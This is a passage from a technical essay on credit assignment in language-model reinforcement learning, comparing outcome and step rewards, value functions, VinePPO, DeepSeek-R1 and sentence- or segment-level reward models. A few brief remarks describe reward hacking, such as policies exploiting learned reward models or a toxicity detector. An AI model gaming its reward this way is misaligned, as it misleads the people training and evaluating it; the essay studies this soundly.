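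Algorithms reduce the noise in this estimate by subtracting a baseline $b$ from $R$. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the next-token probabilities add up to one, which makes $\nabla\log\pi$ average to zero. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, is the same throughout a response, so every token still gets the same weight, $R - b$. Tokens in one response can get different weights only if the baseline also depends on the text before each token, as PPO's value function does.

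### Ten independent sentences

Suppose a response has ten sentences, each right with probability 0.9 regardless of the others, and its score is the number of right sentences. Let $X_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. Training can weight the update for a sentence by the total score or by that sentence's own score. The variances of these two weights are

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{10} X_i\Big) = 10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.9, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_i) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

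If an answer has ten sentences, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the average score is 0.9 for a sentence and nine for the whole answer. When training weights each sentence by its own score minus the average, a right sentence always gets +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. When training uses the total score minus its average instead, the weights are the same on average, but the other nine sentences add noise with a variance of 0.81. A right sentence then gets a negative weight 23% of the time, because at least two of the others are wrong. A wrong sentence gets a weight of zero, and so no penalty, 39% of the time, because the other nine are all right.

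How much this noise affects the update depends on the choice that training is adjusting. A choice between two equally good phrasings has no effect on the score, so its update should average zero. The update's variance is proportional to the variance of the weight, so using the total score makes the update's variance ten times as large, and training would need ten times as many responses to average the noise down to the same level. For a parameter that controls whether the sentence is right, the signal is stronger and the variance of the update increases less, from 0.058 to 0.131, a factor of about 2.3. Both factors grow with the number of sentences.

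The example favours separate scores because its sentences are independent. In the rice answer, a mistake in the division would spoil the multiplication after it, so the weight for the division should include the multiplication's score too. It can still leave out earlier scores, since a sentence can't affect the text before it. With ten sentences, leaving out earlier scores lowers the variance of the weight from 0.9 to an average of about 0.5.

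### A task that the policy rarely solves

More samples can overcome noise, and the number needed is predictable. A different problem arises when nearly all responses get the same reward. Suppose the policy solves a task 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and GRPO samples groups of eight. The probability that a group contains no success is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all fail or all succeed. Out of 1,000 groups, or 8,000 responses, it learns from only about 77 groups.

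When a group contains one success, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. This training signal is strong but rare. The table shows how often all the rewards in a group are identical.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

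Better credit assignment doesn't help when all eight answers in a group fail, because there is no success to trace back to particular tokens. The options are to sample more answers, train on easier tasks until the success rate rises, or reward partial progress. Only rewarding partial progress requires a finer reward, and it works only if some failures get further than others.

### What a value function adds

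The change in the value function's prediction $V$ at each token can serve as that token's advantage. With $V$ equal to the actual reward $R$ once the response is complete,

$$\delta_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t = R - V(x)$$

The changes in a value function's prediction from one token to the next add up to the difference between the reward and the initial prediction. This spreads a single outcome over the tokens without any new labels.

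Suppose the policy always gets the rice arithmetic right, then recommends the fridge half the time, for a score of 1.5, and the counter the other half, for a score of 0.4. An accurate value function predicts the average, 0.95, throughout the arithmetic and falls to 0.4 at "on the counter". The arithmetic gets an advantage of zero, and the bad advice gets the whole −0.55.

The value function is only an estimate, so PPO usually blends the change at each token with later changes, a method called generalised advantage estimation:

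$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the immediate change in the prediction, which is precise if the value function is accurate but misleading otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - V(x, y_{<t})$. The arithmetic then gets an advantage of −0.55 whenever the counter follows and +0.55 whenever the fridge follows. These values average to zero but bring back much of the noise. The usual setting is $\lambda = 0.95$.

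Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 causes trouble in long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found that performance fell from the start of training as the responses became shorter. One cause was that $\lambda$ also affects the targets from which the value function learns. In the target for a token $k$ places before the end, the final reward is multiplied by $\lambda^k$. At 0.95, less than 1% of the reward is left after 100 tokens, and practically nothing after 1,000.

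The other cause was the value function's starting point, which developers often copy from the reward model. The reward model has learned to score complete responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the value function's predictions rise as the text gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better. Each rise counts as a positive advantage. These advantages add up most for the earliest tokens, which pushes the policy towards short responses.

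Yuan and colleagues trained the value function before starting on the policy, and set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value function while keeping it at 0.95 for the policy. The score on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. The reward was still a check of the final answer, so the whole improvement came from better use of the same sparse reward. *VAPO* (2025) builds on both changes. According to *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), VAPO outperformed DAPO, which has no value function.

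Even so, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) found that methods without a value function dominate current practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model, gives a reason that better settings would not remove. Long reasoning often includes false starts that the model later corrects, so the first half of a response may reveal little about whether the answer will be right. In a comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies less on the value function to locate credit.

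### How much better credit speeds up learning

If value functions work badly, their failure to beat GRPO says little about how much good credit assignment helps. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how much it helps by replacing the value function with direct sampling. They had the policy write several new continuations from each step in a response and averaged the outcomes. If the policy succeeds in two of eight attempts from the start of a step and in six of eight from its end, that step gets an advantage of 0.5.

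They kept PPO's other settings and the same right-or-wrong reward, and tested the method on two sets of maths problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each training iteration was generally slower because of the extra sampling, but training reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Test accuracy was also higher at the same training accuracy. I think this is the cleanest evidence that crude credit assignment slows learning, because the reward itself did not change. It also shows that extra computation can make up for some of the slowdown without labels for each step.

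Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value function barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps, and that most steps hardly changed the probability of success. Most steps in a response are therefore like the choice between two good phrasings in the ten-sentence example, where the total score adds the most noise compared with a separate score for each sentence.

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. With ten equally long steps and eight continuations from each, the extra text is equivalent to 44 complete responses. Grouping tokens into longer steps reduces the computation but makes credit assignment coarser. It is also unclear how much of the speedup carries over to responses of tens of thousands of tokens, which have more points to sample from and can require very long continuations.

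### Outcome rewards in theory

The experiments above concern particular algorithms. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines the broader claim that learning from outcomes is inherently harder than learning from step rewards. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the difference is at most a polynomial in the number of steps.

They start with a fixed dataset $D$ of responses, each with $H$ steps and only a total reward. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions, they choose the step-reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals:

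$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R) \in D} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a response, $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step taken. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use $\hat{r}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward that $\hat{r}$ predicts for a policy $\pi$ is close to the true one:

$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

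It is surprising that totals reveal anything reliable about steps, since errors in different steps could cancel out. Suppose $\hat{r}$ overrates the counter advice by 0.5 and underrates the arithmetic by 0.5. Its total for the counter answer is right. But if it rates the fridge advice correctly, its total for the fridge answer, which has the same arithmetic, is 0.5 too low, so a dataset containing both answers exposes the mistake. The proof extends this idea by showing that errors can't keep cancelling in situations that occur often in the data, because answers with different beginnings and endings pass through them.

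The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true step-reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover what the new policy will do. A check of the final answer satisfies the first assumption, since every step but the last gets a reward of zero. The theorem's step rewards then contain no information beyond the outcome. A process reward model instead estimates whether each step is correct or makes success more likely, so the theorem does not show that such estimates are useless.

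Coverage is a more serious obstacle. $C$ is the largest factor by which any combination of situation and step is more likely under the new policy than under the policy that produced the data. Suppose that at each of ten steps the new policy always takes an option that appears in the data half the time. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, $C$ is 2. If the situation includes the whole history, the complete sequence of choices is $2^{10}$ times as likely, so $C$ is 1,024. The second case applies to language models because each token's context is all the text before it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their method to token-level DPO. Step rewards have the same coverage problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds, but the guarantee becomes too weak to predict how much data a language model needs.

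The polynomial factor also matters in practice, because "no harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a difference large enough to decide whether a training run is affordable. Keeping the error bound constant as $H$ grows takes data in proportion to $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could take up to 1,000 times as much data. The tenfold noise in the ten-sentence example is well within that allowance.

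Jia and colleagues also studied building step rewards from outcomes by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. They proved that the advantage of each step under any fixed policy is a valid step reward, because the expected sum of those advantages differs from the true expected reward only by a constant. Rewarding each step with the expected final reward after it does not always work. In one example they constructed, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at least a third of the reward scale. This is probably because such a reward counts a promising position again at every step after the policy reaches it.

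Their theorem covers only data collected in advance, while most reinforcement learning for language models collects new responses during training. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studied that case and again found outcome and step rewards nearly equivalent when a single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. Under that condition, outcome rewards needed at most about $H$ times as many attempts as the standard guarantee for step rewards.

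Without good coverage, the equivalence can fail completely. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ numbers. With step rewards, an algorithm can learn it in a number of attempts roughly proportional to $d^2$. With outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts grows exponentially with $d$ for every algorithm, because the problem becomes as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat except near one hidden direction. As in the task with a 1% success rate, nearly every attempt returns the same uninformative result. An outcome reward can therefore make learning much harder even when a task has few steps.

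### DeepSeek-R1 and outcome rewards at scale

The best-known practical argument for outcome rewards is *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They rewarded correct final answers, or programs that passed tests, and also rewarded putting the reasoning between the required tags, but they did not score the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, responses grew longer, and the model learned to check its work and try other approaches.

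This refutes the claim that a sparse reward can't teach long reasoning, but the conditions were favourable. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses in total. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 responses has a 93% chance of containing at least one success. That figure is only a rough guide because the training questions varied in difficulty, but the run clearly began far from the 1% case.

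Earlier attempts with two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity and report that the models became repetitive as responses got longer. A low initial success rate could also have contributed. Size alone can't explain the result, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after similar training, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

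Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training pipeline. They found such models good at reranking finished answers and helpful in guiding search, but judged the benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the added computation.

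Two of these reasons concern the difficulty of getting accurate step scores, and the last concerns exploitation, which affects any learned reward. None implies that accurate step scores would slow learning. Guo and colleagues also avoided learned reward models that score whole answers to reasoning problems, because those can be exploited too. They chose between a reliable rule applied once and a less reliable model applied many times, so their choice doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. They also caution that their failures don't show that process reward models can't work.

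### When sparsity is a real cost

Task length matters most clearly for agents, which are models that act over many turns by running tools and reading the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews research on credit assignment up to July 2026. A reasoning response typically has 500 to 30,000 tokens, while an agent's attempt at a task may take 100 turns or more. In one setup on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the attempt fails and the only reward is for the outcome, a bad command on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of good ones after it.

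Success is also rarer on longer tasks. If each of 64 turns has a 90% chance of going right and no mistake is recoverable, the agent succeeds 0.1% of the time and 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At 99% per turn, it succeeds 53% of the time, and almost every group contains both successes and failures for the model to learn from. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show why a small difference in reliability can decide whether an outcome reward works on a long task. Long tasks also delay the reward. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took so long, and their model, DeepSeek-R1, improved much less on those tasks than on maths.

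Fewer studies directly measure how much a single score hinders learning for agents than for maths. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents, but does not rank them because their experiments are too different to compare. The argument that sparse rewards hold agents back therefore relies more on the number of steps that share one score than on controlled comparisons like that of Kazemnejad and colleagues.

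Resampling is also harder for agents. A model can resume a maths solution from any point because the solution is only text, but restoring an agent's text does not restore the files it changed or the websites it visited. Zhang proves that it may not even be possible to determine from a saved transcript whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent retries a command exactly when a server is down, the transcript doesn't record the server's state, and the agent always completes the task. The retries may have rescued the task when the server was down, or they may have been unnecessary and would have broken something had the server been up. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so a finer reward computed from the transcript alone could not distinguish them.

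A single score gives a noisy training signal when a response can contain many separate faults, even if the response is short and success is common. Suppose a summary makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and earns a reward only if all ten are right. About 35% of summaries pass, so nearly every group of eight contains both successes and failures. Yet the average failed summary has 8.5 correct claims, and training discourages them along with the wrong ones. Scoring each claim separately would remove that noise if the scores were accurate. The steps of a maths solution are harder to score separately because they all contribute to one answer, and a wrong step may be harmless if the model corrects it later.

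## Scoring the parts of an answer in preference training

Most open-ended writing has no answer key, so scoring its separate claims or sentences requires judgement. The most laborious method is to have people or a strong language model label each part. Researchers can also train a reward model on preferences between whole answers in a way that makes it score the parts. The easiest method, which needs no new labels or training, is to take an existing reward model's score at many points in a response instead of only at the end.

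### Labels for each part

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark errors in a small model's answers to factual questions. The workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked facts that were wrong or unsupported by the supplied passages, and noted missing information. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a clause was irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore trained a relevance model to score clauses, a factuality model to score sentences and a completeness model to score whole answers.

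The relevance and factuality models are classifiers. They learn by minimising $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability they give to the workers' label for a clause or sentence. They then score it +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they do. The completeness model learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. During PPO, token $t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[t = T_j^{k}\big]\, R_k(x,y,j)$$

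minus the usual KL penalty. Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that model $k$ gives to the $j$-th unit of the response, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of that unit. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose these models judge every sentence of the counter answer relevant and find a factual error only in the last. Before the completeness score is added, the two sentences of arithmetic earn 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 each, and the storage advice earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the penalty falls on the sentence with the error. But any other relevant and true sentence would also earn 0.8, even if the user didn't need it, so the reward favours long answers unless the relevance model penalises padding. When Wu and colleagues removed that model, answers grew by about three quarters, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the factuality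 model instead, the answers became short and direct but contained many invented facts.

For comparison, the same workers also chose between whole answers. Wu and colleagues trained a single reward model on those choices, then trained another policy against it. Each kind of labelling took about six minutes per question. The policy with fine-grained rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance and left out less information. When the workers compared overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other policy's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. With only 200 test questions, that difference could be due to chance.

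The experiment simultaneously changed the labels, the number of criteria and where rewards were given, and the labels may have mattered most. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time. The policy with finer rewards therefore also had more accurate rewards, so we can't infer much from its advantage about the effect of placement alone.

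A language model can supply such labels more cheaply than people can. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score each sentence from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They used a separate prompt for each aspect so that one score would not influence another. They chose sentences because longer units mix good and bad text and shorter ones are hard to judge.

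They did not train a reward model on these labels but put the scores directly into the DPO loss. The new loss matches the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response with the $N$ lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one, where $N$ is the number of sentences in whichever response has fewer:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_{c,k}\, \ell_{c,k} - \beta\, r_{r,k}\, \ell_{r,k}\big), \qquad \ell_{k} = \sum_{t \in k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

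The subscripts $c$ and $r$ stand for the chosen and rejected responses, and $\ell_k$ measures how much more probable training has made sentence $k$. The coefficient $r_{c,k}$ or $r_{r,k}$ is a weighted average of the sentence's five scores. Sentences outside the selection do not affect the loss. Both answers in the rice pair have three sentences, so the selection has no effect there, and training still makes the correct arithmetic in the counter answer less probable.

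Li and colleagues compared the method with plain DPO on the same responses. One of their tests was Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to 500 difficult requests with those of a reference model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 29.4% of comparisons after training with DPO, 29.8% with sentence scores for helpfulness alone, and 30.3% with sentence scores for all five aspects. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these results are indistinguishable. The gain was clearer for a Llama 3 model with no earlier preference training, which rose from 3.7% with DPO to 6.9% with all five aspects. That test did not include the version with helpfulness alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scoring sentences and how much from the additional criteria. The full method also used detailed verdicts from GPT-4o, which plain DPO did not, and a closely related model,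 GPT-4 Turbo, judged the results.

### Part scores learned from whole-answer preferences

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a reward model to score short segments using only preferences between whole answers. They cut the text where the starting policy is unsure what comes next. Within a phrase the next token is usually easy to predict, while the start of a new phrase is not. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the policy's prediction,

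$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A token with an entropy above 1.75 starts a new segment. If the logarithm is natural, this is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. In the counter answer, "Leftover cooked rice keeps", "for two days" and "on the counter" might become separate segments, because several continuations are plausible at each break.

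The reward model gives each of the $S$ segments a score $r_i$, and the answer's score is their average:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} r_i, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r)\big)$$

The labels don't mark which segment made an answer better. The model has to infer this from many pairs, and it learns to give higher scores to phrases that appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

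PPO then maximises the sum of the segment scores, although the reward model learned from their average. With a sum, extra segments raise the reward whenever their scores tend to be positive. Yin and colleagues correct for this by estimating the mean and spread of scores at each relative position in a response. They subtract the mean from each segment's score, divide by the spread and share the result equally among the segment's tokens.

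Segment rewards outperformed a whole-answer reward only with this correction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's, and a length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. With Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) as the starting model, segment rewards with the full correction gave a win rate of 31.1%, compared with 27.1% for a whole-answer reward. With simpler corrections or none, the win rate for segment rewards fell to between 17.3% and 20.3%, and the answers grew longer. With the full correction, segment rewards also beat whole-answer rewards on two other starting models, by 26.2% to 19.4% and by 25.1% to 21.2%.

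Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, used sentences, which a separate segmentation model finds. A reward model's output at the end of a sentence reflects everything up to that point, so they score sentence $c_i$ by how much it changes the output:

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

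If all sentences had the same fixed weight, the intermediate outputs would cancel when added up. Only the outputs for the full answer and for the prompt would remain, and training would produce an ordinary whole-answer reward model. The sentence-level model therefore learns a weight for each of the $n$ sentences:

$$e(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \hat r(c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

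Here $q$ is a list of numbers computed from the whole response, and $k_i$ is a similar list computed from the response up to sentence $i$. The better $k_i$ matches $q$, the more sentence $i$ counts. The score $e$ goes into the Bradley-Terry loss as before.

Suppose the counter answer's sentences change the output by +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9, and the fridge answer's by +0.3, +0.3 and +0.2. With equal weights of one third, the two answers score −0.10 and 0.27. If the model puts a weight of 0.6 on the storage advice and 0.2 on each of the other sentences, they score −0.42 and 0.24. The gap grows from 0.37 to 0.66 because the sentence in which the answers differ has more weight.

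The resulting reward model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a whole-answer model with the same base and data on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known preferences. Qiu and colleagues trained one policy on the combined score at the end of the response and another on the weighted scores at the ends of sentences, to separate the effect of this accuracy from the effect of where the scores were placed. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting policy.

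| Reward | 3-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer model, score at the end | 56.0% | 59.7% |
| Sentence-level model, combined score at the end | 60.3% | 63.4% |
| Sentence-level model, scores at sentence ends | 60.3% | 71.5% |

A more accurate reward improved both policies by about four points. Moving the scores to the sentence ends added another eight points for the larger policy and nothing for the smaller one. This is the most informative comparison of its kind because the last two rows use the same reward model. However, the size of the placement effect is very uncertain, since only two policies were tested and their results differ.

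### Redistributing an existing score

A reward model normally produces its score at the last token, but the same output layer can produce a number after any token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use those numbers to divide up the score of an existing reward model. An earlier version of the paper called the method R3HF. A token's reward is the change in the score when the policy adds that token:

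$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = R(x,y) - R(x)$$

The intermediate scores cancel again, leaving the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. The table shows this for the counter answer, with tokens grouped by sentence.

| Text so far | Reward model's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.7 | |
| Plus the division | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Plus the multiplication | 1.3 | +0.3 |
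| Plus the counter advice | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The changes add up to −0.3, and adding back the prompt's 0.7 gives the original score of 0.4. The fridge answer ends at 1.5, so its last sentence receives +0.2 and its changes add up to 0.8. The prompt's score is the same for both answers, so the fridge answer leads by 1.1 before and after redistribution.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Shaping gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward. These additions cancel along any path, except for the potentials at its two ends. If the potential of an unfinished response is the reward model's score for it, and the potential after the end is zero, the shaped reward for every token is the $\tilde r_t$ above. The total reward changes by an amount that depends only on the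 prompt, so the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for the original one, with or without a KL penalty.

Redistribution therefore keeps the reward model's errors. If the model scores confident statements too highly and gives the counter answer 1.5 instead of 0.4, the counter advice receives +0.2 instead of −0.9. Training then reinforces the dangerous sentence directly, and the policy may learn the mistake sooner than with a single score.

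Redistribution doesn't add information about quality either. If PPO's value function were perfectly accurate, the advantages would be the same with or without redistribution, because the expected future reward at each point would fall by the amount already given. It therefore helps PPO only when the value function is inaccurate, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found value functions to be. In a method without a value function, the rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to $R(x,y) - R(x,y_{<t})$. This is the whole-answer score minus a baseline that depends on the text before the token, so different tokens get different weights.

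Wu and colleagues had already applied the idea to sentences in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The baseline policy received one Perspective score for the whole text. The two rewards had the same total apart from a constant, so they differed only in where the reward was placed in the text. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence scores. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence scores, and the text remained more fluent by an automatic measure. This is good evidence that placement can speed up learning, even in texts of at most 48 tokens. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score,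 so the experiment can't show whether the policy had learned to exploit the detector.

Li and colleagues tested redistribution on question answering, using PPO. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 59.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% when the policy was trained with a single score. They also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. Redistribution still beat the single score when the noise was as large as the usual spread of rewards within a response.

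Another method divides the final reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token influences the model's internal representation. Its average reward on the same questions was −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO, which doesn't divide the reward. A fixed total therefore doesn't make every division harmless over a training run of ordinary length. RED's own division also had mixed results with RLOO, an algorithm without a value function. In a test that combined rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

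### What a reward model makes of unfinished text

Redistribution relies on scores for unfinished text, but most reward models are trained only on complete answers. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well such scores predict the final preference. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and checked whether the reward model scored the beginning of the preferred response higher. It did so 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

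Not all of these disagreements are errors. The two rice answers begin with the same arithmetic, so no judge could tell them apart before the storage advice, and other answers begin badly but end well. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stood in for human judges and were shown only the beginnings, their choices also often differed from the final preference. The reward models matched those judges' choices more than 65% of the time at every length. A reward model may therefore score the text so far sensibly and still predict poorly how the full response will turn out.

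Xie and colleagues therefore trained reward models on shortened pairs with a weighted Bradley-Terry loss. A reference reward model sets the weight of each pair. If it scores the beginning of the rejected response higher, the weight is zero. Otherwise the weight is $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's implied preference, so pairs with a larger score difference count for more. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 1.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 2.7.

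Xie and colleagues used the new reward models to guide a search, in which a fixed policy proposes several continuations and the reward model picks which to keep. Results in GPT-4's evaluation improved by 3.6% to 10.3%. A score that predicts the final preference acts as a value function, so it may also be useful in reinforcement learning, but they did not test that.

Reward models trained on whole answers have had mixed results when used to score unfinished text in reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues used such a model to score segments, and the trained policy's length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, below the 18.9% of the untrained policy. Its answers also shrank to less than half their original length. One likely reason is that each segment received the model's score for the text so far, not the change in that score. If unfinished text scores low, each additional segment lowers the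 total reward, so the policy does best by writing short answers.

Using differences between scores avoids that problem, but Qiu and colleagues had trouble with those too. When they redistributed a whole-answer model's score over sentences, the raw win rate of their 3-billion-parameter policy dropped from 71.6% to 54.9%, and its answers became half as long. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the raw win rate hardly changed, and the length-controlled rate rose from 59.7% to 65.0%. Redistribution takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but these results are no reason to expect it to work on a new model without adjustment.

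### Sentences, segments or tokens

The main objection to scoring tokens is that many of them mean little alone. A tokeniser may split a word into fragments such as "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. In examples from Yin and colleagues, a token-level reward model gave high scores to parts of words and kept rewarding tokens in sentences that repeated earlier ones. Their segment-level model gave the repeated sentences low scores throughout.

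Long units have the opposite problem, because a single score covers both good and bad text. One version of the RED paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, presents an answer about the first king of Belgium as a success. The answer correctly names Leopold I, whereas the policy trained with a single score denied that Belgium had a king. But the answer also says that Leopold led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days' Campaign of 1815, when in fact Wellington and Blücher led them. A judge comparing whole answers would rightly prefer this answer to the denial, and training on that preference would reinforce the false claim along with the true one.

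Punctuation is an unreliable guide to where the units should end. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The sentence is true, but a scorer that cuts at commas would mark its first half as false. They express the choice of unit as a trade-off between two kinds of error:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in S_k} (r_t - \bar r_k)^2 \;+\; K\sigma^2$$

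Here $K$ is the number of units in the response, $r_t$ is the true value of token $t$, $\bar r_k$ is the score that all tokens in unit $S_k$ receive, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term grows when a unit mixes good and bad tokens, and the second grows with $K$.

Where an answer is split into units can matter as much as how many units there are. For example, an answer might have twelve tokens, the first eight worth +1 each and the last four worth −1 each, with a noise variance of 2. If each unit's score is the average value of its tokens, scoring the whole answer as one unit gives an error of 12.7, and scoring each token separately gives 24. Splitting the answer into two units gives an error of 4 if the split comes after the eighth token, but 9.3 if it comes after the sixth.

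The second term is right if the noise is independent across tokens, because it then averages out within a unit. A reward model's systematic errors don't average out. For example, a preference for confident statements affects every token of the counter advice, and no choice of unit removes it.

Li and colleagues split the text where the token reward changes sharply, then train only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the reward for the whole answer. If the counter answer gets a negative reward overall, training makes the storage advice less likely and skips the correct arithmetic. In adversarial comparisons with the base model, the model trained this way won 86% of the time, over ten points more than one trained the same way but without this selection. However, the rule depends on the reward for the whole answer being right. If the reward model wrongly gives the counter answer a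 positive reward, training skips any segment with a negative reward, which may be the one that could have corrected the mistake.

Two of the studies trained policies with several scoring units under otherwise similar conditions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and average answer lengths for Yin and colleagues' Phi3-mini and Qiu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy. The studies used different opponents and judges, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

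| Unit | Yin: win rate | Yin: length | Qiu: win rate | Qiu: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 2,164 | 59.7% | 1,587 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 2,626 | 71.5% | 1,447 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 2,257 | not tested | not tested |
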